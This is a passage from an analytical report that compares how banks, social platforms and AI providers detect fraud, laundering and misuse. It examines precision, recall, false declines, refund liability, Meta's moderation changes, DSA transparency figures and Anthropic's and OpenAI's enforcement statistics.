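| Investigators' findings only | 73% | 32% |
| Findings and late labels, pooled | 61% | 25% |
| Findings and late labels, in two models whose scores are averaged | 77% | 37% |

The delay lowered precision, measured per payment, by six percentage points, because shoppers' habits and thieves' methods keep changing. A one-week delay is also optimistic, since some cardholders rarely read their statements.

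Investigators' findings are recent, but they cover only cards that already looked suspicious. A model trained only on these findings was good at picking the riskiest payments but poor at ranking the rest. It ranked a random fraudulent payment above a random genuine one 87% of the time, compared with 94% for the model trained on late labels. Training one model on both kinds of label wasted the findings, because the older payments vastly outnumbered them.

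A standard remedy for a biased sample is to give more weight to the kinds of case it underrepresents. Here, that lowered precision from 73% to 68% for the model trained on findings. The payments that investigators are most likely to check are also the most likely to be fraudulent, so the remedy gave the least weight to the most useful examples.

None of these methods can correct for fraud that both the software and the cardholder missed. The bank labels such a payment as genuine and trains the next model on that label, which makes the model less likely to flag similar payments. The test data contain the same wrong labels, so the precision figures can't show how common they are. Checking some payments at random would help, but Dal Pozzolo and colleagues consider this unrealistic. Investigators would ignore requests to check payments that are probably genuine, and each such check would leave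 a riskier payment unchecked.

### Fraud rates and stronger authentication

The European Banking Authority and the European Central Bank collect fraud figures from payment companies across the European Economic Area (EEA). According to their *2025 Report on Payment Fraud*, about 17 million of the 111 billion payments made in 2024 with cards issued in the EEA were fraudulent, or roughly one in 6,500 (0.015%). By value, the fraud rate was 0.033% overall, 0.091% for remote payments such as online purchases, and 0.007% for payments in person.

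Fraud made up 0.068% of remote card payments by number, less than a third of the rate in Dal Pozzolo and colleagues' larger dataset. Their data came from one company about ten years earlier, so the gap is weak evidence that card fraud has fallen. But a bank with today's average rate shouldn't expect to match their precision, because a much smaller share of its payments would be fraudulent.

EU law requires strong customer authentication for many electronic payments, in which payers prove who they are in two ways, such as with a password and a code sent to their phone. EBA (2025) credits the rule with reducing fraud and notes that the card fraud rate was 17 times higher when the recipient was outside the EEA, where the law doesn't require such checks. That gap probably overstates the rule's effect, because the payments being compared are of different kinds and purchases from distant shops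 may be riskier anyway.

In the data, authenticated card payments had lower fraud rates than other card payments. Among credit transfers, which move money directly between bank accounts, the authenticated ones had higher rates. The EBA and ECB think this is because banks authenticate the larger and riskier transfers. Such selection could also distort the card figures, in either direction.

Authentication stops a thief from posing as the account holder, but not from persuading the account holder to pay. A customer who believes a fake letter from the bank's security team will pass every identity check and send the money. In 2024 such manipulation accounted for 74% of the value of fraudulent credit transfers, up from 65% the year before.

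### Honest payments that banks refuse

The EBA and ECB count fraudulent payments but not false declines, which are legitimate payments that a bank refuses. False declines are hard to count because a refused payment leaves no transaction to dispute. The bank learns of its mistake only if the customer complains, and many customers will use another card instead. An AI provider that blocks a harmless request has the same difficulty, because the user may reword the request or switch to another model without complaining.

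The best-known survey figure comes from the consultancy Javelin, which estimated in 2015 that 15% of American cardholders had had a payment wrongly declined in the past year. The false positive rate, measured as a share of payments, could be much lower. If each cardholder made 300 payments a year and 15% of cardholders had one wrongly declined, the rate would be 0.05%.

Companies that sell fraud-prevention software often say that false declines cost merchants $443 billion a year, a number from a forecast for 2021 by the consultancy Aite Group. The number is poor evidence of how often banks turn away honest customers, because it circulates mainly through vendors, who have an interest in a large number, and it can't be checked against official statistics.

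### Money laundering, where nobody complains

Banks also have to look for money laundering, which brings no disputes because the sender and the recipient both want the payment to go through. Software flags patterns such as repeated cash deposits just below a reporting limit. Staff review the alerts and report suspicious customers to the authorities. Many countries forbid banks to tell customers about such a report, so staff can't resolve an alert by calling the customer and discussing it openly, as card investigators do.

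People in the industry often say that 95% of these alerts are false. One common source is a 2018 Reuters commentary in which Joshua Fruth wrote that staff close more than 95% of alerts at the first review. A survey by the Bank Policy Institute, which lobbies for large American banks, provides firmer numbers. The 19 participating banks reviewed about 16 million alerts in 2017 and filed about 640,000 suspicious activity reports, or 4 for every 100 alerts. The institute wanted lighter rules, so it had a reason to publicise wasted work, but its numbers support a figure of around 95% for alerts that lead to no report.

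The figure is a share of alerts, although people often call it a false positive rate, which would be a share of innocent customers. No one established that the customers behind the closed alerts were innocent. Staff found too little to report, and a clever launderer would try to hide the evidence.

Banks rarely hear back from law enforcement about the reports they file. Among banks in the survey that kept track, the median bank heard back about 4% of its reports. Some of the others may have been useful, since investigators can search old reports years later, but the bank doesn't find out which. Its labels are therefore mostly its own staff's decisions, and a model trained on them learns to reproduce those decisions, including the mistakes.

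### Who pays for a missed fraud

A bank has more reason to look for fraud if it has to pay for what it misses. In the EEA in 2024, customers bore 38% of the losses from card fraud but about 85% of the losses from fraudulent credit transfers.

Britain changed this balance in October 2024 for authorised push payment (APP) fraud, in which a fraudster tricks someone into sending money. Payment firms must now refund most victims, usually within five business days and up to £85,000 per claim. The sending and receiving firms each pay half. Firms can refuse if the customer was too careless, but not if a vulnerability left the customer less able to spot the scam. Many large banks already refunded victims under a voluntary code, but the receiving firm, which held the fraudster's account, generally paid nothing.

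Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026), which Britain's Payment Systems Regulator (PSR) commissioned, covers the rule's first year. The value of scams was about 21% lower than in 2023, a fall of £73 million a year. The share of losses that firms refunded rose from 54% to 65%. PSR (2026) gives a refund rate of 88% for the first 18 months, but that excludes claims the rule doesn't cover, such as those for payments abroad.

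The rule applied to every firm at once, so Frontier Economics had no control group. It looked at whether fraud fell most where the incentive had grown most. The five firms that had received the most scam money, relative to their total payments, cut that rate by between 52% and 94%, while the five that had received the least cut it by at most 23%. Firms with unusually bad figures in one year tend to improve the next year anyway, so this pattern probably exaggerates the effect of the rule. Interviews support at least part of that effect. One firm said its new liability led to a review by the chief executive and was "the main driver behind the investment" in new models, payment holds and monitoring of incoming money.

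Publishing firms' fraud figures seems to have had much less effect. The regulator has published them since October 2023, and firms told Frontier Economics that they used them mainly to compare themselves with competitors.

The new controls and paperwork cost firms an estimated £44 million to £56 million a year, which leaves a net benefit of £17 million to £29 million. But some fraudsters may have moved to payments that the rule doesn't cover. Losses from international scams rose from £21 million in 2023 to £60 million in 2025. If the rule caused all of that increase, and if scams that victims are slow to report fell as much as the others, the net result is between a loss of £4 million and a gain of £8 million. Frontier Economics expects the true result to be positive because fraud would probably have grown without the rule. Its totals leave out victims' distress and the inconvenience to honest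 customers whose payments firms delay, because it couldn't put a price on either.

A right to a refund could also tempt people to invent scams. Firms rejected only 0.5% of claims by value as invented, although a few suspect more lying than they can prove. Many victims never complain, which is a much bigger problem. In a January 2025 survey, only half of scam victims had asked for their money back.

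### Borrowing the method for hosted models

Stolen API keys are the closest match to card fraud, because a customer's complaint about the charges gives the provider a reliable label. For other misuse, providers can still copy how fraud teams use a limited number of reviews. They can rank accounts instead of individual requests, measure precision on the accounts that staff have time to check, and train separate models on recent findings and older labels.

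An AI provider would make a serious mistake if it assumed, as banks do, that a lack of complaints usually means nothing is wrong. Banks can assume that most undisputed payments are genuine because cardholders have a reason to check their statements. In the earlier illustration of hidden misuse, complaints led to action in only 6 of 1,000 cases. A provider that counted the remaining accounts as innocent would train its classifier on 994 examples of misuse labelled as harmless.

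Complaints may also arrive too late to produce a label. Frontier Economics cites evidence that victims of investment scams may take as long as 18 months, on average, to report them. OpenAI and Google's Gemini API normally keep logs for only a month or two, so if a bank passed on a scam letter that a customer had reported, the provider might have no records left to compare it with.

Liability would be even harder to transfer. Every bank payment leaves a record of the sending and receiving accounts, so Britain could split the cost between two known firms. A scam letter has no such record of which model wrote it. Without liability, the provider loses nothing directly when a scam succeeds, and it has earned a little from the fraudster's requests. Some of the people Frontier Economics consulted already complain that the British rule puts the burden on payment firms and spares the online platforms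 and telecoms companies where many scams begin. An AI provider is usually even further from the payment than those companies are.

A provider looking for private requests for help with biological weapons is in much the same position as a bank looking for money laundering. Nobody will complain about the model's answer, and the police may never say whether a report was right, so the provider's own reviewers will supply most of the labels. The provider can test those labels by having a second person judge some cases without seeing the first decision. It can also label random samples of unflagged accounts, which it needs anyway to estimate recall.

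## What happened when social platforms scanned more or less

In January 2025 Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, cut back its scanning for less serious violations, such as insults, and began to rely more on people reporting them. It kept scanning automatically for illegal and severe material, such as terrorism and child exploitation. The change is the closest thing to a large trial of moving from proactive monitoring to complaints, and Meta has published figures from before and after it.

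Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said at the time that the company would "catch less bad stuff" but would also take down fewer innocent people's posts and accounts, according to Information Age. The digital rights group EFF strongly criticised the looser hate speech rules that Meta announced alongside the change, but thought that relying less on automated flags should, in theory, lead to less censorship.

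### Meta's figures before and after

Meta's main measure of what it misses is prevalence, the estimated share of views that go to rule-breaking content. A prevalence of 0.08% means 8 views in every 10,000. In the table, violent content means graphic material such as footage of a killing, while threats belong to a different category.

| Quarter | Bullying (share of Facebook views) | Violent content (share of Facebook views) | Mistaken removals, by Meta's account |
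|---|---|---|---|
| Q4 2024 | 0.06–0.07% | 0.06–0.07% | 10–20% of removals in December |
| Q1 2025 | 0.07–0.08% | about 0.09% | US mistakes down by half since Q4 2024 |
| Q2 2025 | little change | higher | US mistakes down by more than 75% |
| Q3 2025 | higher | 0.19–0.20% | under 10% of removals on Facebook, under 13% on Instagram |
| Q4 2025 | little change | 0.15–0.16% | similar, apart from a brief bug |
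| Q2 2026 | little change | 0.20–0.21% | about 9% on Facebook, 8% on Instagram |

The prevalence of violent content tripled in 18 months, and Meta gave a different explanation in almost every report. According to Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025), people were sharing more of it, and the effort to reduce mistakes also contributed. *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025) attributes the next rise to that effort alone. *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) mostly credits better training for the reviewers who label the sampled posts, which would mean that much of the rise came from a change in measurement. The fall at the end of the year followed adjustments to automated detection, according to *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026). *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) attributes the latest rise to real-world events.

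The second-quarter explanation is the most believable of these, because Meta had no incentive to admit that its own changes had let more violent content through. That explanation and the fall after Meta adjusted its detection suggest that scanning affects how much of this material people see.

Bullying rose much less, and it had been far more common a few years earlier. *Our Approach to Addressing Bullying and Harassment* (Davis and Bhattacharyya, 2021) gave Meta's first estimate, 0.14–0.15% of Facebook views. By the third quarter of 2022 it had fallen to 0.08%, according to Meta's *Q3 One Pager* (2022).

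Removals changed much more than prevalence did. Meta removed about 5.8 million hateful posts and comments from Facebook in the last quarter of 2024. The number fell to 3.4 million in the next quarter, the lowest since 2018, according to Engadget's *Facebook sees rise in violent content and harassment after policy changes* (2025). By the third quarter of 2025 it was 1.2 million. On Instagram it fell from 7.4 million to 2 million over the same period. Removals for bullying fell from 7.9 million in the first quarter of 2024 to 5.1 million a year later, according to EMARKETER's *Meta’s content moderation pullback cuts takedown errors, removals* (2025).

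Meta itself also found less of the content it removed. Its proactive detection of bullying fell 20% over the first three quarters of 2025, according to Social Media Today. Little seems to have changed for severe material. Meta acted on 33.2 million pieces of child sexual exploitation content in the first half of 2026 and found more than 97% of them before anyone reported them, according to The New Indian Express' *5.3 million child exploitation content pieces acted on in India* (2026).

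### How much of the fall in mistakes came from removing less

Meta reduced mistakes by turning off automated systems that were wrong too often, giving others more information, raising thresholds, and sometimes requiring more than one review before removing a post. These steps should raise precision, the share of removals that are correct. But as Social Media Today pointed out, a company that removes less will make fewer mistakes even if its precision stays the same.

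The published figures suggest that the second effect was large. Meta's error rate was between 10% and 20% of removals before the change and about 8% or 9% by mid-2026, so it fell by roughly half, and possibly by much less. The reported fall in the number of US mistakes was more than 75%. (The comparison is rough, because the later error rates are worldwide and the 2024 estimate left out large spam attacks.)

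Suppose a platform makes 1,000 removals, of which 15% are wrong. It then cuts removals to 400 and the error rate to 10%. Wrong removals fall by 73%, from 150 to 40. They would have fallen to 60 even if the error rate had stayed at 15%, so most of the improvement comes from removing less. Correct removals also fall, from 850 to 360. Whether the change is worthwhile depends on how harmful the 490 rule-breaking posts that now stay up are, which the number of wrong removals doesn't measure.

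Meta also reports that it wrongly removes less than 0.1% of all posted content. This is close to a false positive rate, since nearly all content is innocent, and it is compatible with about one removal in ten being wrong. Both figures count pieces of content, so they don't show how often Meta wrongly closes whole accounts. *Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* (Constantin, 2026) described these closures as a continuing problem.

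### Why the trial is hard to read

When Meta changed its scanning, it also loosened its policy on hateful conduct, so some posts that it would have removed in 2024 no longer broke any rule in 2025. That lowers both removals and prevalence, since prevalence counts only violations of the current rules. In July 2026 an Australian royal commission on antisemitism asked Benjamin Good, Meta's global director of core policy, for a plausible explanation of the 79% fall in removals of hateful content from Facebook. He replied, "I truly don't know, and I don't want to speculate," according to The Jerusalem Post's *Meta rejects claims 2025 policy changes fueled rise in antisemitic content*.

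Meta's prevalence figure for bullying covers only what a reviewer can recognise without deeper context, as its *Bullying and Harassment* explains, so it leaves out the cases where the change should matter most. Bullying often depends on context. A comment about someone's shoes can be friendly or cruel, and often only the target knows which. Facebook's *How Are We Doing at Enforcing Our Community Standards?* (2018) gave this as the reason the company had found only 15% of the bullying it removed before someone reported it. If reports missed the bullying that needs deeper context to recognise, the published figure wouldn't change.

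Meta also does the measuring itself. An outside firm examined its enforcement figures, but Meta's *Report of Management on the Internal Controls* (2022) covers only the last quarter of 2021. Engadget noted that Meta did not explain how it had calculated the first 50% fall in mistakes. Meta has changed how it trains reviewers and was planning to use AI to help estimate prevalence, so a small change between quarters may reflect the new methods.

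The campaign group CCDH independently analysed nearly 8 million Facebook comments aimed at 100 members of Congress in the six months before and after the change. Abusive comments rose from 24,000 to 78,000, and violent threats from 1,800 to 7,600, according to Security Management's *Violent Threats on Facebook Quadruple Against U.S. Congressmen* (2026). CCDH applied one definition to both periods, so a change in what Meta's rules count as abuse can't explain the rise.

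CCDH used language models to classify the comments, with an accuracy of about 79%, according to Ynetnews' *Meta reduced content moderation and threats of violence, hate speech jumped fourfold*. If this means that 79% of flagged comments really were abusive, about a fifth of the total is wrong. But the same error rate in both periods would not turn a flat trend into a threefold rise. The timing is a bigger problem, because a new president and Congress took office in the same month that Meta changed its policy, and people may have written more threats for that reason. Comments from the earlier period may also have had more time to disappear before CCDH collected them.

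CCDH's count and Meta's can both be right. Meta averages over everything people see on Facebook, most of which is harmless, while CCDH looked at people who attract an unusual amount of abuse. The figures support the claim that less scanning led to fewer wrongful removals. They also make it fairly likely that more abuse reached frequent targets, but they can't show how much of the increase the change in scanning caused.

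### A proactive rate of 99% with half the violations left

Platforms often describe their scanning with the proactive rate. This is the share of violating content they found before anyone reported it, out of all the violating content they acted on. TikTok told the royal commission that it had proactively removed 98% of violating content in Australia in the first quarter of 2026, according to Information Age. The proactive rate leaves out violating content that TikTok never removed, so the figure doesn't show that TikTok caught 98% of all violations.

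Suppose users post 20,000 items that break the rules. The platform finds and removes 9,900 by scanning and removes another 100 after complaints. The remaining 10,000 stay up.

Proactive rate = 9,900 / (9,900 + 100) = 99%

Recall of scanning = 9,900 / 20,000 = 49.5%

The proactive rate can also move in the wrong direction. If the platform's staff stopped reading most complaints and removed only 10 reported items instead of 100, the rate would rise to 99.9%, even though more violations would stay up. If staff handled complaints well and removed 5,000 reported items, the rate would fall to 66%, even though the platform would catch about three quarters of all violations.

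A change in counting can also raise the proactive rate without any improvement in scanning. Until 2023, when a user reported a Facebook post, Meta also treated the comments under it as reported. Meta's *Corrections and adjustments* (2024) records that the proactive rate rose for several types of violation when the company stopped doing this.

An average over all rules can also hide weak results in one category. The Law Society Journal reported that Oboler, an expert witness at the same royal commission, said TikTok relied heavily on the public to flag antisemitic material. This may be consistent with TikTok's 98%, which covers all its rules, including those on nudity and spam.

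### What the European reports add

The EU's DSA requires large platforms to report actions they take on their own initiative separately from actions that follow notices. Since early 2026 they have had to use a common template. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) examines the first reports on this template from eight platforms, covering the second half of 2025. The table gives the platforms' own figures, and its last column shows the recall they report for their automated moderation.

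| Platform | Own-initiative actions for breaking platform rules | Actions after Article 16 notices | Own-initiative actions per notice action | Reported recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 171.8 million | 155,213 | 1,100 | 52% |
| Instagram | 55.9 million | 89,275 | 630 | 73% |
| TikTok | 258.7 million | 95,993 | 2,700 | 94% |
| YouTube (excluding ads) | 30.0 million | 418,761 | 72 | 0.15% |
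| X | 20.9 million | 388,095 | 54 | 99% |
| Snapchat | 19.8 million | 2,961 | 6,700 | 95% |
| Pinterest | 184.3 million | 1,362 | 135,000 | 93% |
| LinkedIn | 4.0 million | 484 | 8,300 | 87% |

The ratio can't show what share of all enforcement begins with a user, so it isn't evidence that complaints hardly matter. The two columns count different things. An Article 16 notice alleges that content is illegal, while most own-initiative actions enforce the platform's own rules, including those against spam. Someone who presses an ordinary report button because a post is cruel hasn't necessarily sent an Article 16 notice.

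The numbers also depend heavily on the source. Platforms have to send the EU a record of each decision, and the totals in that database should match their reports. Snapchat's report lists thousands of times more own-initiative actions than actions after notices, but the database contains about 0.7 million own-initiative actions and nearly 1.8 million actions after notices. The two sources agree fairly well for Facebook and Instagram. X sent the database no records of own-initiative actions against violations of its rules.

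The recall figures need similar care. Facebook's 52% is believable, since a company has little reason to invent such an unflattering number. Facebook also reported 96% precision and an accuracy that rounds to 100%, which illustrates why Wei and colleagues wanted platforms to report precision and recall instead of accuracy. YouTube probably used a different definition of recall, since its 0.15% can hardly mean that its systems miss nearly everything. Trujillo and colleagues found that several platforms also broke these figures down by country when the template asked for languages. Given these inconsistencies, comparing Facebook's recall with TikTok's would be unwise.

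Reversals on appeal seem to offer a check on wrongful removals, but they cover only contested decisions. The European Commission reported that independent dispute bodies handled more than 1,800 disputes about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok in the first half of 2025, and overturned the platform's decision in 52% of the closed cases. The table lists hundreds of millions of actions, and only a tiny group of people cared enough to pursue a case, so 52% is far too high an estimate of the overall error rate. Platforms' internal appeals cover many more decisions, but they are harder to compare because some end without a decision, for instance when the user withdraws, and only Pinterest reported any partial reversals.

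### Automatic matching and manual notices on YouTube

Copyright on YouTube is a cleaner comparison, because scanning and complaints deal with the same kind of violation on the same site. YouTube's scanning system, Content ID, works much like the matching of known abuse images. Copyright owners supply reference copies of their songs and films, and Content ID compares each new upload with them. When it finds a match, it makes a claim for the owner, who has chosen in advance whether to block the video, collect its advertising revenue or just track its audience. Only owners with a lot of material to protect can use Content ID, but anyone else can look for copies themselves and request their removal through a public web form.

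Content ID made more than 722 million claims in the first half of 2021, according to YouTube's first copyright transparency report. These were the great majority of copyright actions on the site. Uploaders disputed about 3.7 million of the claims, or 0.5%, and won about 60% of those disputes. So at least 2.2 million claims, or 0.3%, did not hold up.

The true error rate is probably higher, because many people who receive a mistaken claim don't dispute it. The claim may cost them only a few cents of advertising revenue, or they may fear legal trouble. The process also favours the claimant, who makes the first decision on a dispute. But uploaders are most likely to contest the claims they think are wrong, so the 60% can't be applied to undisputed claims.

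Manual requests were far fewer and more open to abuse. YouTube judged that more than 8% of the videos named in requests through the public form were targets of abusive requests, such as those that probably made a false claim of ownership. The 8% is YouTube's own judgment, while Content ID's 0.3% comes from uploaders who disputed claims, so the two can't be compared as error rates. The 8% figure still suggests that restricting who can complain keeps out many bad complaints, though the restriction also makes honest small creators use the slower route.

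Matching can still go wrong when the reference files carry false ownership claims. Two men in Arizona collected more than $23 million in royalties by claiming other people's songs through YouTube's system. The software could match the songs, but it couldn't determine who owned them. It also can't determine whether a clip's use in a review or parody makes it legal.

### How often users' reports are right

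A German law of 2017, which the DSA has largely replaced, produced some of the clearest figures on user reports. In the first half of 2018, Facebook removed or blocked 21% of the items that people reported under the law, YouTube 27% and Twitter 11%. These rates aren't comparable with Meta's 90% precision, because a report only starts a review, while Meta's figure covers posts it has already removed. Even at these rates, reported items are a good place for reviewers to look, since violations are much rarer among posts in general.

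These percentages also depend on the platform's own decisions about reports, which are sometimes wrong. Facebook at first left up at least four antisemitic posts that appeared during the royal commission's hearings, then removed them when someone asked for a second look. The Anti-Defamation League, a group that campaigns against antisemitism, reported hateful and extremist content to Instagram and found that 93% stayed up, according to The Jerusalem Post. The group chose the posts by its own judgment, so some may have been within Instagram's rules. Still, a platform can have a low rate of action because its reviewers are careless, even when the people reporting are not.

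Organised false reporting is a different problem from honest error. In December 2021 Meta said it had removed a network in Vietnam that used real and duplicate accounts to file hundreds, and sometimes thousands, of false complaints against critics of the government. Some people also file false reports to make money. In 2019 YouTube sued a man for sending false copyright notices against people who made Minecraft videos and demanding payment to withdraw them. He settled for $25,000.

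A platform makes such attacks easier if it treats the number of reports as evidence. A thousand complaints are strong evidence that something is wrong with a post if they come from independent strangers, but only about as much evidence as one complaint if the accounts are following one person's instructions. An AI provider has the same weakness if it automatically counts complaints about a customer's chatbot towards a suspension.

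### Posts have an audience

Meta could scan less because it could rely on user reports. Someone other than the poster usually sees an insulting post and can click a button to report it. Even with billions of people able to report posts, removals of hateful content fell by 79%, although Meta's looser rules account for part of that drop.

Usually no outsider reads a private conversation with a model, so an AI provider that stopped scanning for scam letters, as Meta did for insults, would receive few reports in place of the scans. A provider could reasonably rely more on user reports for public material, such as Grok's replies on X.

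Meta chose what to scan for by severity, and kept scanning for the worst material. A provider of hosted models also has to consider who else can see the misuse, since a fairly minor fraud may be just as invisible to outsiders as a request about weapons. Meta's ways of reducing mistakes are easier to copy, because a provider can switch off a classifier that is usually wrong, or ask for a second review before it acts, whether or not the content has an audience. Meta's way of measuring prevalence is harder to copy, because Meta samples views of shared posts, while an AI provider would have to sample private conversations.

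## What AI providers' own enforcement figures show

AI providers mostly publish counts of their own enforcement actions, such as how many accounts they banned. A count can rise because misuse grew, because detection improved, or because the provider started punishing something it used to tolerate. The counts are still useful because they come from hosted models rather than from banks or social networks.

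### Bans, appeals and reversals

Anthropic banned 1.1 million accounts in the second half of 2024 and 11.4 million in the first half of 2026. It also publishes how many banned users appealed and how many bans it reversed.

| Period | Bans | Appeals | Reversals | Appeals per ban | Reversals per appeal | Reversals per ban |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 3.3% | 4.2% | 0.14% |
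| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 5.1% | 2.9% | 0.14% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.6% | 3.3% | 0.12% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 3.5% | 10.6% | 0.37% |

In late 2025, Anthropic reversed 3.3% of the bans that users appealed, or 0.12% of all bans. The false positive rate can't be calculated from these figures because it depends on how many innocent accounts Anthropic has, and its transparency page doesn't give a total.

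The number of wrong bans is also uncertain. As with YouTube's copyright claims, some people never contest a mistake, so the 42,000 reversals in early 2026 are close to a minimum. If unappealed bans were wrong as often as appealed ones, there would be about 1.2 million wrong bans. That is probably too high, since an innocent customer has more reason to appeal than a fraudster with many other accounts. If Anthropic had 100 million innocent accounts (a made-up number), its false positive rate would be between 0.04% and 1.2%.

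The share of appeals that succeeded more than tripled in 2026. Anthropic may have become less careful about banning accounts, which is plausible because it banned nearly eight times as many as in the previous half-year. But its reviewers may also have become more lenient, or the mix of bans may have changed. For instance, someone banned for being in the wrong country may find it easier to prove their innocence than someone banned for fraud.

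### What the bans are for

The bans cover much more than harmful use. In August 2025, Anthropic described them as enforcement of its Usage Policy, which sets out what customers may not do with its models. By January 2026, its description also included enforcement of its consumer and commercial terms and its policy on supported regions. The total can therefore include people banned only for using the models from a country Anthropic doesn't serve, alongside people banned for writing malware. It isn't clear whether the earlier totals left out such bans or Anthropic just described the totals more briefly.

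Unauthorised distillation, in which a company trains a model on the answers of a competitor's model, breaks these rules. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused the AI labs DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. That is an average of 8,000 accounts per lab, so the number of banned accounts can be far higher than the number of offenders. But 24,000 is only about 0.2% of the bans in early 2026, so these three campaigns explain very little of the jump.

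Anthropic's growth could explain more of the rise in bans. Its revenue was about eight times as high in the second quarter of 2026 as in the third quarter of 2025, and bans rose by a similar factor. But revenue is a poor substitute for the number of accounts, because existing customers may have spent more.

Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts in six months, more than the 10 million accounts that the imaginary provider in the earlier calculations had in total. That example assumed 1,000 of the 10 million were misusing the service. If most of Anthropic's bans were correct, rule-breaking of all kinds is far more common than the example assumed. Serious misuse could still be as rare as in the example, since it may account for a tiny share of the bans.

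### Reports of child sexual abuse

Both companies publish how many reports they send to the CyberTipline, which the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC) runs. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page lists 126,597 reports for the first half of 2026, covering 126,226 pieces of content. In the first half of 2025, OpenAI sent 75,027 reports covering 74,559 pieces, so reports rose 69% in a year.

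The reports don't count offenders, or even different pictures. OpenAI may send several reports about the same user or the same image, and it sends additional ones when it has more information about egregious cases, such as continuing abuse of a child. The total is the product of several things:

Reports = users × share who offend × recall × reports per offender caught

A 69% rise in reports could happen even if the share of users who offend stayed the same. If OpenAI had 30% more users and its scans caught a 30% larger share of offenders, reports would rise by 69%, because 1.3 × 1.3 = 1.69. A provider could measure the effect of better scanning by running its old system alongside the new one for a few weeks and counting how many reports each would produce.

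Anthropic's figures are smaller but give more detail about how it found the material.

| Period | Sent to NCMEC | Detection methods |
|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 421 pieces of content | Hash matching |
| January–June 2025 | 613 pieces of content | Hash matching |
| July–December 2025 | 5,005 pieces of content | Hash matching and classifiers |
| January–June 2026 | 15,079 reports | Hash matching (12,614), a classifier for new material (2,018), other cases (193) |

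A larger number of uploads probably accounts for much of the growth since early 2025. Anthropic first mentioned classifiers in the same period as the eightfold rise in late 2025, but the breakdown for 2026 makes better scanning a less convincing explanation. Hash matching, which Anthropic had used all along, produced 84% of the 2026 reports, and those alone were about 20 times the entire total for early 2025. The matching may also have improved, for example through a larger database of known images, and Anthropic switched from counting pieces of content to counting reports.

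Hash matching and the classifier produced 97% of Anthropic's reports in early 2026. Anthropic classes another 193 reports as other kinds of exploitation, such as grooming and trafficking, and doesn't explain the remaining 254. So at most about 3% could have started with a complaint. This is a rare published figure on how an AI provider finds misuse, but it covers the kind of misuse that suits scanning best, because someone has already identified most of the images and the person who uploads one has no reason to report it. For scam letters, the share that scanning finds could be far lower.

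### What counts as own initiative

OpenAI and Anthropic also publish spreadsheets for 2025 in the format that the DSA requires, which separate own-initiative actions from actions taken after notices, as the social platforms' reports do. The own-initiative figures are not a reliable measure of what scanning caught.

OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* defines own-initiative moderation as any action that didn't follow an official order or a notice, and says this includes "both proactive and reactive enforcement". Suppose a bank emails an OpenAI investigator about a scam, and the investigator closes 40 accounts. Unless OpenAI treats the email as a formal notice, all 40 closures would seem to count as own-initiative, even though no scan was involved.

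The counting rules also make any ratio between the two columns harder to interpret. Removing a piece of content and closing the account behind it counts as two actions, and a warning counts as a suspension. Notices appear under the kind of violation the sender alleged, even if OpenAI acted on a different one or found none.

Much of the misuse in this report's examples would also be missing from the data. OpenAI's figures cover EU users of ChatGPT, its search feature, its directory of customised chatbots, its developer forum and the first version of the video generator Sora. The list doesn't include the API, so a thief using a stolen key wouldn't appear in either column. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) covers only some features of its Claude.ai app, from May to December 2025. It includes web links that an outside search company blocked at Anthropic's direction,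 which has little to do with catching customers who misuse a model.

### How investigators found particular cases

Threat reports, in which providers describe operations they have shut down, can show how a case began and how much damage was done before the provider acted, which totals cannot. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. The table shows six of the report's influence operations (covert attempts to sway public opinion).

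| Operation | How Anthropic found it | What happened before the ban |
|---|---|---|
| Pro-Russian radio content in the Central African Republic | Tip from the research group INPACT/All Eyes on Wagner | Daily broadcasts and forged government documents |
| About 70 fake news sites, which Anthropic traced to a French advertising agency | Its continuing investigations in the region | At least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages, with little sign of real readers |
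| A platform for manipulating elections in Malaysia | Internal detections | About 1,000 fake accounts on X, with no evidence that the content reached real communities |
| Writing for Russian state media | Internal detections | Published articles, at least one item on air, and false claims about Moldova's president before an election |
| Propaganda for three Iranian state institutions | Internal investigations | Posts on several platforms, including channels sympathetic to Iran's Revolutionary Guards |
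| Fake news for rural Bangladesh | Internal investigations | At least 1,500 headlines and 300 false stories, from one person with 29 accounts |

An outside tip came first in one of the six cases. We can't use this to estimate how much misuse comes to light through tips, because Anthropic picked the cases for being notable and new, and says they aren't typical. Even if the cases were a random sample, six is so few that the result would be consistent with a true share anywhere from under 1% to 64%.

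"Internal investigations" is also a vague description. An investigator may start from a hunch, a classifier's flag, which is proactive monitoring, or a newspaper article, which is closer to a complaint. Anthropic doesn't make clear what prompted the investigations in the Iranian and Bangladeshi cases.

The one tip came from INPACT/All Eyes on Wagner, specialists who had investigated the radio station and its links to the Wagner Group, a Russian mercenary organisation, and could help confirm who was involved. An ordinary listener in Bangui would have had no sign that a model had helped to write the news bulletin. After the ban, Anthropic used what it had learned to build automated detection for similar operations. The complaint therefore improved the scanning, much as cardholders' disputes help banks train their fraud models.

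Anthropic argues that it has an advantage over social networks because it can see an operation while someone is still planning it and writing the material. The Malaysian case and the fake news sites give this some support, since neither seems to have reached many people. But the operators may just have been bad at attracting readers. Anthropic can't see what happens to text after it leaves Claude, so it relies on public sources to judge how far the text spread.

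The dates also suggest that some operations ran for months. The fake news sites were publishing by 11 September 2025, and Anthropic's report covers disruptions from December onwards, so the network was active at least 11 weeks before Anthropic disrupted it. The false claims about Moldova's president came before the vote on 28 September, at least two months before the earliest possible ban.

### Weeks to detect, hours to attack

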